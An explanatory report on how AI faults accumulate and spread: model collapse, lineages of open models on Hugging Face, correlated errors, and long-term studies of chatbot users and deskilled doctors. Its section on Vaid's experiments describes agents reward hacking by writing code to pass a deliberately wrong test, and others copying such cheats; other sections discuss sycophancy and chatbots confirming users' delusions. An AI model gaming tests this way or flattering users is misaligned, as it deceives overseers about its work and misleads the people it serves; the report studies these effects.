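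In the insurance example, the error rate grew by 10% with each version. The evidence from Roe and colleagues suggests that training on the previous version's decisions would more probably leave the rate unchanged or reduce it. The rate could grow if insurers kept scoring the model's decisions and preferred those that paid out less, because each round of training would then push the model further towards underpayment. Sycophancy could grow in the same way, since users often prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update partly because the model flattered users.

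Roe and colleagues used fairly small models and few training examples, and they simulated the preferences instead of asking people. Their results therefore can't show how fast a trait would grow in a commercial model, but they do identify the kind of training that developers should watch.

### Model collapse

A lineage of models can also lose information from one version to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues warned in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually stop reflecting what human writing is like, which they called model collapse. In the early stage a model loses rare content, and in the late stage its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

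The main cause is sampling. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 10,000 items in a body of text, and each generation learns from 10,000 items that the previous one wrote. The chance that a sample misses the phrase is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. Once a generation has missed it, no later generation can learn it. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training data perfectly, about 84% of phrases this rare would be gone after ten generations. Imperfect training and limits on what a model can represent add further errors.

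Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a replacement dataset of the same size and trained the next generation on that. The models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance got only slightly worse.

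Later work focused on whether the human data is kept or replaced. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, but the comparison only required a fixed starting point.

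They also explained the difference with a simple mathematical model. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is proportional to n. If data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i² as much, because its output is a small part of a growing collection. The total is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.65. After ten generations, the error is 10 units with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation.

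Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Without those assumptions, it constructs cases where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This contradicts the other results less directly than it seems to, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

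Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability, and conclude that models need more human data than earlier theory implied. If the rarest possible output has a probability of one in a million, and the model samples in the ordinary way, the formula requires more than a million human examples for every synthetic one, which no developer could achieve. But the theorem proves only that this much human data is sufficient, so a developer who uses far less may still avoid collapse.

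Some of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. One group found that the error of an image model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the most catastrophic predictions unrealistic, since developers don't delete all their human data after each generation, but they think rare content is under threat.

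Developers who collect text from the web are closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Older human text is still available, and a developer who has kept a copy can train a new model on it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, which is plausible for a model cut off from human data but not for the field as a whole.

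The loss of rare content matters more for accumulative harm, because an average can hide it. Suppose a model makes errors in 5% of common cases and 10% of rare ones, and that rare cases are 1% of the total. The next version makes errors in 4.8% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. The overall error rate has fallen from 5.05% to about 4.95%, so the new version looks better, even though people with unusual illnesses or little-used dialects might now get twice as many wrong answers.

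### Cheating that spreads between running agents

Habits can also spread between AI agents while their weights stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The study ran 17 experiments, each with a design and predictions fixed in advance. They involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

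Each agent received a programming problem with several tests. One test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test required, which the instructions forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents cheated in 33% of cases even in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted any code that passed the tests.

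Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents seem to take an "accepted" label as permission to cheat and to learn the method from the code, which is still visible when the label is "rejected".

An honest agent's warning worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After reading the warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82% when the record labelled it as accepted.

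Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheat could spread. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was set to cheat in every round and 64 were set to be honest. On one programming problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents gave no warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, no agent followed the planted cheater's example in any of 3,055 submissions. The evidence that cheating spreads through networks therefore comes from a single problem, and Vaid's other experiments are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat.

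The results also depend on the model. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The other OpenAI models in the study and two small open-weight models cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a different study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the Opus 5.5 result doesn't show that Claude models in general resist copying cheats.

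Vaid tested whether agents kept cheating after the task where they picked up the habit. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the habit disappeared when the conversation ended, because it was in text that the next agent didn't receive.

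In principle, this makes cheating among agents easier to correct than a defect in a model's weights. A company could delete the cheat from the shared record, although Vaid hasn't tested whether that would stop the spread. But companies keep code repositories for years, and every new agent that works on the code can read what earlier agents left there. Developers also train new models on code. If accepted cheats entered the training data, a habit that had depended on a shared record could become part of a model's weights. Vaid says it is an open question whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour.

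## Counts of how publicly released models branch

In the experiments on inheritance, one researcher chose the parent of each new model. Outside the laboratory, thousands of developers make that choice separately, and many record it on Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used those records in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* to draw family trees for the 1.86 million models the platform hosted at the time.

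### How large and deep the trees are

Every model on the platform has a record with tags for details such as its licence, languages and task. If the uploader names a parent, another tag records the parent and how it was modified. Besides fine-tuning and merging, the common methods are adapters, which are separate add-ons of the kind that LoRA trains, and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. Laufer and colleagues collected all the records and linked each model to its recorded parent.

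One of the resulting trees begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models. Eighteen of them derive directly from IBM's original, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantization. Only two of the 18 have descendants, but the tree already spanned five generations when the researchers recorded it.

Most lines of fine-tuned models are short. Of the 191,072 models with a recorded fine-tuning parent, 21% also have a recorded grandparent and 6% have a recorded great-grandparent. But some lines run to nearly 40 generations, and a fault could have entered at any generation.

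### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-child pairs and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the terms too. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, that licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. The uploader may be breaking Google's terms, and a company that builds on the child may never learn that those terms exist.

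Model cards, the pages that describe a model's intended use and known risks, also get shorter from parent to child. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivative models have cards whose wording suggests that software wrote them. A short card does no harm if it refers readers to a thorough card for an earlier model, but derivative cards can easily omit a warning.

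Base models often list many languages, while the models fine-tuned from them tend to list one or a few, usually including English. The study measured what uploaders wrote about their models and did not test the models, so it doesn't prove that the fine-tuned models have lost the other languages. A model whose record lists only English may still answer well in Thai. Changes to Hugging Face's forms can also look like changes in the models.

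Two models derived from the same parent have records that resemble each other more than either resembles the parent's. Random copying errors would make the two less like each other than like the parent, because each would differ from it in its own way. Developers who may never have met are therefore making similar changes, perhaps because they serve the same market or use software that fills in the same fields. Open models as a whole have moved toward fewer restrictions and shorter warnings, and this did not require anyone to decide that they should.

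### Which families dominate

By February 2026 the platform had 2,556,240 model records. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) found usable parent links for 750,495 models and built a network of 685,139 after cleaning the data. About 44% of the network belongs to a single connected group. That group includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which their developers trained separately, so its members don't all share an ancestor. Models with several parents connect these separate families. Laufer and colleagues had predicted that merging might eventually connect nearly every model on the platform.

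New derivatives increasingly come from one model family, Alibaba's Qwen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted their derivatives, excluding those with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged for home computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

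Qwen's odds against all other families thus rose from 1:99 to about 69:31, growing roughly 24% a month for 25 months. In the earlier example of selection, a variant with a 10% copying advantage needed 48 cycles to grow from 1% to 50% of the population. The counts don't show why developers preferred Qwen, and they aren't evidence that its models have a particular flaw. But if the models do share one, it has spread with them, whether or not anyone who chose Qwen knew about it.

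Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. In March, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000, or over 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compares Alibaba's claim with Hugging Face's August figure of 151,448, which is 2.6 times Meta's total. Constellation Research puts Google second with 82,506 and quotes a growth rate of about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

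Many of these uploads probably have few users. About half of all models on the platform have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automatic test can fetch the same model a thousand times, while a company might download a model once and serve millions of customers with it.

Lambert and Brand therefore also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models processed 31% of the text sent to open-weight models there and Xiaomi's processed 27%, so the family with the most derivatives did not have the most traffic. But OpenRouter's figures cover only the ten most used models each month, so they undercount a company like Alibaba, whose users are spread over many models.

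### Parents that nobody recorded

*TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found family information for only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half had none. Some of the blanks are correct, since a model trained from scratch has no parent. Uploaders also make some family information wrong by copying records from other models or editing them.

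Researchers can sometimes recover a missing link between a model and its parent from the weights. The method in *modelDNA* compares small samples of two models' weights. In a test with eight candidate parents, it identified the right one in all 13 cases where the parent was among them. This works only if the weights are available. If a bank downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own computers without publishing the result, that version could have thousands of users and not appear in any of these counts.

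Family trees also leave out models that influenced another model's training without contributing weights. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, built an AI system that finds such connections by reading technical reports, code and dataset pages. For four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. SmolLM3, for instance, learned from a mathematics dataset that had passed through a filter whose own training relied on Meta's Llama. The models' developers did not know about some of the dependencies. The true number is probably higher, because the system could find only documented dependencies.

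### How far a fix reaches

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 models with known security warnings. One of them, distilbert-student, classifies the sentiment of a text and has more than 655,000 downloads. A security scanner flagged it because its weights are in a file format that can run hidden code on the computer that loads them. Anyone with a scanner can find this defect, and the model's owner could remove it by replacing the file.

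The original model's owner can't replace the files of the 24 models that other people fine-tuned from it. Only four of the 24 have moved to a safer format. Most have never been scanned, though several of the 24 set off warnings. A fine-tuned model in the old format doesn't necessarily contain harmful code, because saving a model after training writes a new file. But a user who sees no warning on its page can't tell whether it is safe or hasn't been scanned. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the warnings stay with the original while people keep reusing the model elsewhere.

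A correction to distilbert-student would automatically reach some of the software that uses it. Hugging Face hosts 82 web applications that refer to the model, and any that fetch the latest file by name when they start would receive the corrected one. But five projects distribute packaged software with the model inside, and those packages would keep the old copy until someone rebuilt them.

Most defective models don't have this many descendants. Only 136 of the 16,977 had any recorded fine-tuned children. Those 136 had 419 children in total, 43 of which also carried warnings. The danger is concentrated in the few flawed models that many people build on.

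A defect in a model's weights is harder to correct than an unsafe file format. After a developer repairs the parent's weights, the steps needed to correct each descendant depend on how it was made. The counts below come from Wei and colleagues and cover all the derivatives in their network, not only defective ones.

| Type of derivative | Number in February 2026 | What its owner or user must do |
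|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 270,177 | Attach the add-on to the repaired parent and check that it still works |
| Fine-tuned model | 243,502 | Repeat the fine-tuning from the repaired parent |
| Quantized copy | 124,908 | Convert the repaired parent again |
| Merged model | 14,455 | Repeat the merge |
| Model trained on the parent's outputs | Unknown | Generate new outputs and train again |

In every row, somebody other than the parent's developer must act. Converting a model again may take minutes, but repeating a fine-tuning run requires the original data and someone who still cares about the model. Some owners would not want the repair, because they branched the model to remove its safeguards. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories of "uncensored" models and related material on Hugging Face.

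Outsiders sometimes find and fix a defect before the original developer does. In January 2025, Daniel and Michael Han of Unsloth, a company that prepares models for others to fine-tune, found errors in Microsoft's Phi-4 and published corrected copies. Willison, in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, recognised the errors as the cause of stray markers at the end of the model's answers. The errors were in small files that accompany the weights, so fixing them required no retraining. Unsloth's builds have since become the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, so its corrections and any mistakes can reach many models.

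New derivatives don't necessarily build on the improved version, either. Wei and colleagues studied 29,286 models that have both a parent and children. For each one, they looked at the derivatives that appeared in the 90 days after its release and calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X is the number that built on the new model but not its parent, Z is the number that built on the parent but not the new model, and Y is the number that built on both. The average score was −0.53. If no derivative built on both, this score would mean that about three developers chose the parent for each one who chose the newer model. These were ordinary derivatives, and a well-publicised repair by the original developer might do better.

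Companies and programmers who use models in their software are also slow to replace them. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed which models they used in only 14% of the updates examined, about a third as often as they changed their software libraries. When they did change models, they usually added a new one and kept the old one.

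### Shared mistakes

A large family of models can seem more varied to its users than it is. Suppose two medical chatbots each answer 10% of questions wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and a patient who checked one against the other would usually discover an error. But if both were fine-tuned from a model that gets 6% of the questions wrong, and neither developer corrected those answers, both would be wrong on at least 6% of questions. They would often be wrong in the same way, and the patient would take their agreement as confirmation.

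Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models share mistakes. Across 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

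Some of this agreement has causes other than ancestry. One wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models that agree on the right answer will appear to share an error. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared different kinds of pairs. In the larger set of models, with accuracy and size held constant, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for pairs with the same basic architecture and 6.6 points higher for pairs from the same company. Architecture is only a rough sign of ancestry, because two companies can train the same design from scratch.

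More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Switching to an unrelated model from a competitor may therefore protect users less than they expect. A few pairs were so alike that they may have an undisclosed connection. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.87% of cases where both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

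Mistakes that models share are hard to find when the model doing the grading makes them too. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. Developers also use models as graders during training. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen3 32B both wrote training examples for Olmo 3 and judged Olmo 3's answers. If Olmo 3 had learned a mistake from those examples, Qwen3 would have had trouble detecting it.

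### Does variety help?

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of using different models by having 20 models score 60 CVs for 30 jobs. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms use one model, they choose the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms each picked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would be left out. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% were left out. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion. Some of the 20% left out may have been unsuitable for the job.

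A shared model was better on some measures. In a further simulation, each firm could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the applicants it ranked highest received several offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the applicants human raters considered best.

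Differences between users could reduce shared mistakes even if everyone uses the same model. The simulated firms all used the same job description, but real employers look for different things, and a model that rejects someone as an accountant might recommend the same person as a web developer. Different wording seems to help less. When Kim and colleagues gave the models two sets of scoring instructions, the scores remained strongly correlated. Insurers that use one model to settle similar claims would get little protection from either, because they all ask it nearly the same question.

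## Studies that follow users and workplaces over time

Family trees and shared mistakes indicate how far a fault could spread among AI systems, but not whether it has left anyone worse off. To find that out, researchers have to study people. When there is no incident to investigate, they can take four steps:

1. Choose an outcome that would be bad for the people concerned.
2. Measure it before those people start using AI.
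3. Measure it again later in the same people or institutions.
4. Compare the change with what happened to similar people who didn't use AI.

A regulator worried that insurers were losing the ability to settle claims by hand could test the same claims handlers every year, without waiting for customers to complain. Suppose the handlers' error rate rose from 5% to 9% in offices that had introduced AI, and from 5% to 6% in offices that hadn't. Something other than AI, perhaps harder claims, probably caused one of the four extra percentage points, and AI is the most likely cause of the other three.

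### Why gradual harm gets overlooked

Li and colleagues identify salience, attribution and measurement as three obstacles to noticing such harm. Anyone can send a safety team a copy of a dangerous answer, but there is no comparable record of a person slowly losing confidence in their own judgement. Attribution is hard because if someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Measurement is also harder, since a test of a chatbot's answers usually has a clear pass mark, while researchers studying its users have to decide which outcome matters, how long to wait and how much change is normal.

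They use the term "trajectory neglect" for people's tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use, because safety work concentrates on vivid disasters, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They object in particular to inferring that a chatbot is safe for sustained use because testers found no unacceptable reply in a sample. Longer test conversations don't solve the problem if testers grade only the last answer. Simulated users can help show whether a chatbot keeps agreeing with someone, but not whether a real person would come to depend on it.

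Long studies are expensive and could delay useful products, so Li and colleagues argue that the amount of evidence required should depend on the product. A tool for one isolated task needs much less than a personal adviser that remembers its users. They also warn that this research can become surveillance, since finding patterns in a person's conversations requires access to them.

### Lessons from social media

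In 2021 Brady and colleagues found that social media users who got positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. A chatbot's replies could similarly influence what a user asks next. Someone who keeps asking for reassurance may have wanted it from the start or may have got used to receiving it, so repeated requests are weak evidence of what that person would have chosen without the chatbot's influence.

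Averages can hide harm to a minority of users. Beyens and colleagues found in 2020 that social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents, worse in others, and little or no difference in the rest. If a chatbot made nine users in ten slightly happier and the tenth much lonelier, average happiness could still rise.

As a remedy, having a chatbot argue whenever a conversation becomes repetitive might do more harm than good. A 2018 study by Bail and colleagues found that showing people opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation.

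Li and colleagues stress that none of this proves chatbots harm people. A feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write a new reply to a user's exact objection and may remember the exchange next week. They suspect this difference strengthens the feedback between user and system, but they present that as a hypothesis to test.

Two trials have begun to test how repeated chatbot use affects people. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different ways of talking with a chatbot, and to different kinds of conversation, for four weeks. The assignments had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the extra use may not have been the cause, because people who were already struggling may have sought it out. In 2026 Ibrahim and colleagues reported that three weeks of repeated interaction with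 a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and left them less satisfied with their dealings with other people. In another study, however, using AI companions made people feel less lonely for a while afterward.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Small trials may miss serious but rare problems. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The team included Anthropic researchers and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values.

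A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For instance, if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic, that counted as mild potential for distorting reality, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

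On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because rating a conversation severe when a human rated it moderate would still count as agreement.

Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a trial in which 1,000 people had one conversation a day for four weeks would contain only about 21 such conversations. But a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, would have 76,000 daily. Severe potential for distorting value judgements or actions was rarer.

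About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mainly asks Claude about a troubled marriage.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual, rather than potential, disempowerment. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

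Most of the groups of conversations that could distort a user's view of reality showed escalation, in which users asked Claude for confirmation, got it, and built further claims on the answer. The pattern resembles that of the hypothetical user who keeps asking a chatbot whether other people can be trusted. But the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user into the next session or find out whether the user had talked to a friend and dropped the idea.

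### Did the problem grow?

To look for a trend from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

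The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it took several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started to leave ratings.

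Better models could even raise the measured rate without making any conversation worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations about health in a month. Fifty of the conversations have moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and 400 of the ratings are complaints about simple factual mistakes. If a new model stops making those mistakes and the 400 users no longer leave a rating, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 8.3%. The study shows that such conversations became more common among those that users rated, but it doesn't establish how much of the increase came from Claude.

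Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment a thumbs up more often than average. Developers use people's preferences to train models, and Roe and colleagues found that preference training can strengthen a trait from one version to the next. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, would push Claude toward disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor increased it much. They used artificial prompts chosen to provoke such answers, so everyday use might give a different result.

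### Signs of psychosis and mania

A company can also count users instead of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", and that about 0.01% of messages contain such signs. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu sets the 0.07% beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported, which implies about 560,000 people a week.

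The 0.07% estimate counts users whose conversations show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It doesn't establish that they have either condition, and it isn't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People had psychosis and mania long before chatbots existed, and the estimate has no comparison group of similar people who don't use ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that a detector for such rare cases will raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users, false alarms would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points.

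A weekly share also doesn't show how long the signs last. If the same 560,000 people showed them every week, the yearly total would be 560,000, which would suggest a lasting condition in a fairly small group. If the signs lasted a week and each week brought entirely new people, the total would be about 29 million, which would suggest brief episodes in a very large group. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by following the same accounts over time, but it would have to keep sensitive information about people in distress.

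The estimate would be more useful as a baseline if OpenAI repeated it with the same method. But the company expects to keep changing its definitions and tools, and warns that future figures may not be directly comparable. OpenAI could solve this by also applying each new method to an old sample, if it could keep one without violating users' privacy.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. This improves what users read, but a study would have to follow the users over time to find out whether they recovered.

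### Doctors who got used to AI

Hospitals already keep records that let researchers compare the same workers before and after a change. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' performance without AI changed after they had got used to its help.

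Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 patients examined before the introduction and 22.4% of the 648 examined after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

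The apparent benefit of AI also depends on the baseline. After doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with it and 22.4% without it. Before then, they had found them in 28.4%, so even with AI they did no better than they had originally. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overestimated the benefits of AI because their control groups included doctors who had already come to rely on it.

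The fall may have another explanation. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 before to 1,382 after. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors may also have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. A comparison with Polish clinics that didn't use AI would have helped, because the suspension affected them too. If detection at those clinics had fallen by 4 points, AI would account for only 2 of the 6 points in the study.

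About two-thirds of the fall came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. When a group starts with an unusually high rate, some decline is likely even if nothing else changes, because part of the high rate was probably luck.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offered a more favourable interpretation, skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the AI to spot adenomas may give more attention to other parts of the job, such as examining the whole surface of the bowel. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

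### Newer studies of skill loss

A Norwegian trial didn't find the same decline as the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

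| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before, once the analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of vigilance may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Polish team couldn't check this because, according to Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors’ diagnostic accuracy*, the mix of patients changed too much for them to continue. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses. Its results aren't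 very precise either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Other results are mixed. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI didn't decline, although doctors may have improved with practice over that time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. Another 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on colonoscopy inconsistent.

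Scientific American cites a US survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey doesn't show that their skills have declined, though their concern can be useful if it leads them to keep practising. The magazine also reports early evidence of skill loss among software engineers.

### When a change becomes a harm

The lower detection rate measured in Poland would be a harm if it left patients worse off, for instance if more of them developed cancer from missed adenomas. This is plausible, since patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. But the Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI arrived as before, so the adenomas they missed may mostly have been less dangerous. The benefits of AI call for the same caution, because no randomised trial has yet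 shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*.

AI can help patients overall even if it causes a harmful loss of skill among doctors. Suppose doctors originally detect adenomas in 28% of patients. After AI is introduced, they detect them in 32% of patients with it and 22% without it. If the AI is used for 90% of patients, the average rises to 31%. Patients benefit on average, but those examined when the system is down do worse than they would have before AI was introduced.

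Sharma and colleagues similarly count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to them or to act on their values. In their view, someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered. For a hospital, the skills that matter in practice are those its staff would need if the AI failed or misled them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Those records would also give researchers the baseline and repeated measurements that they usually lack.

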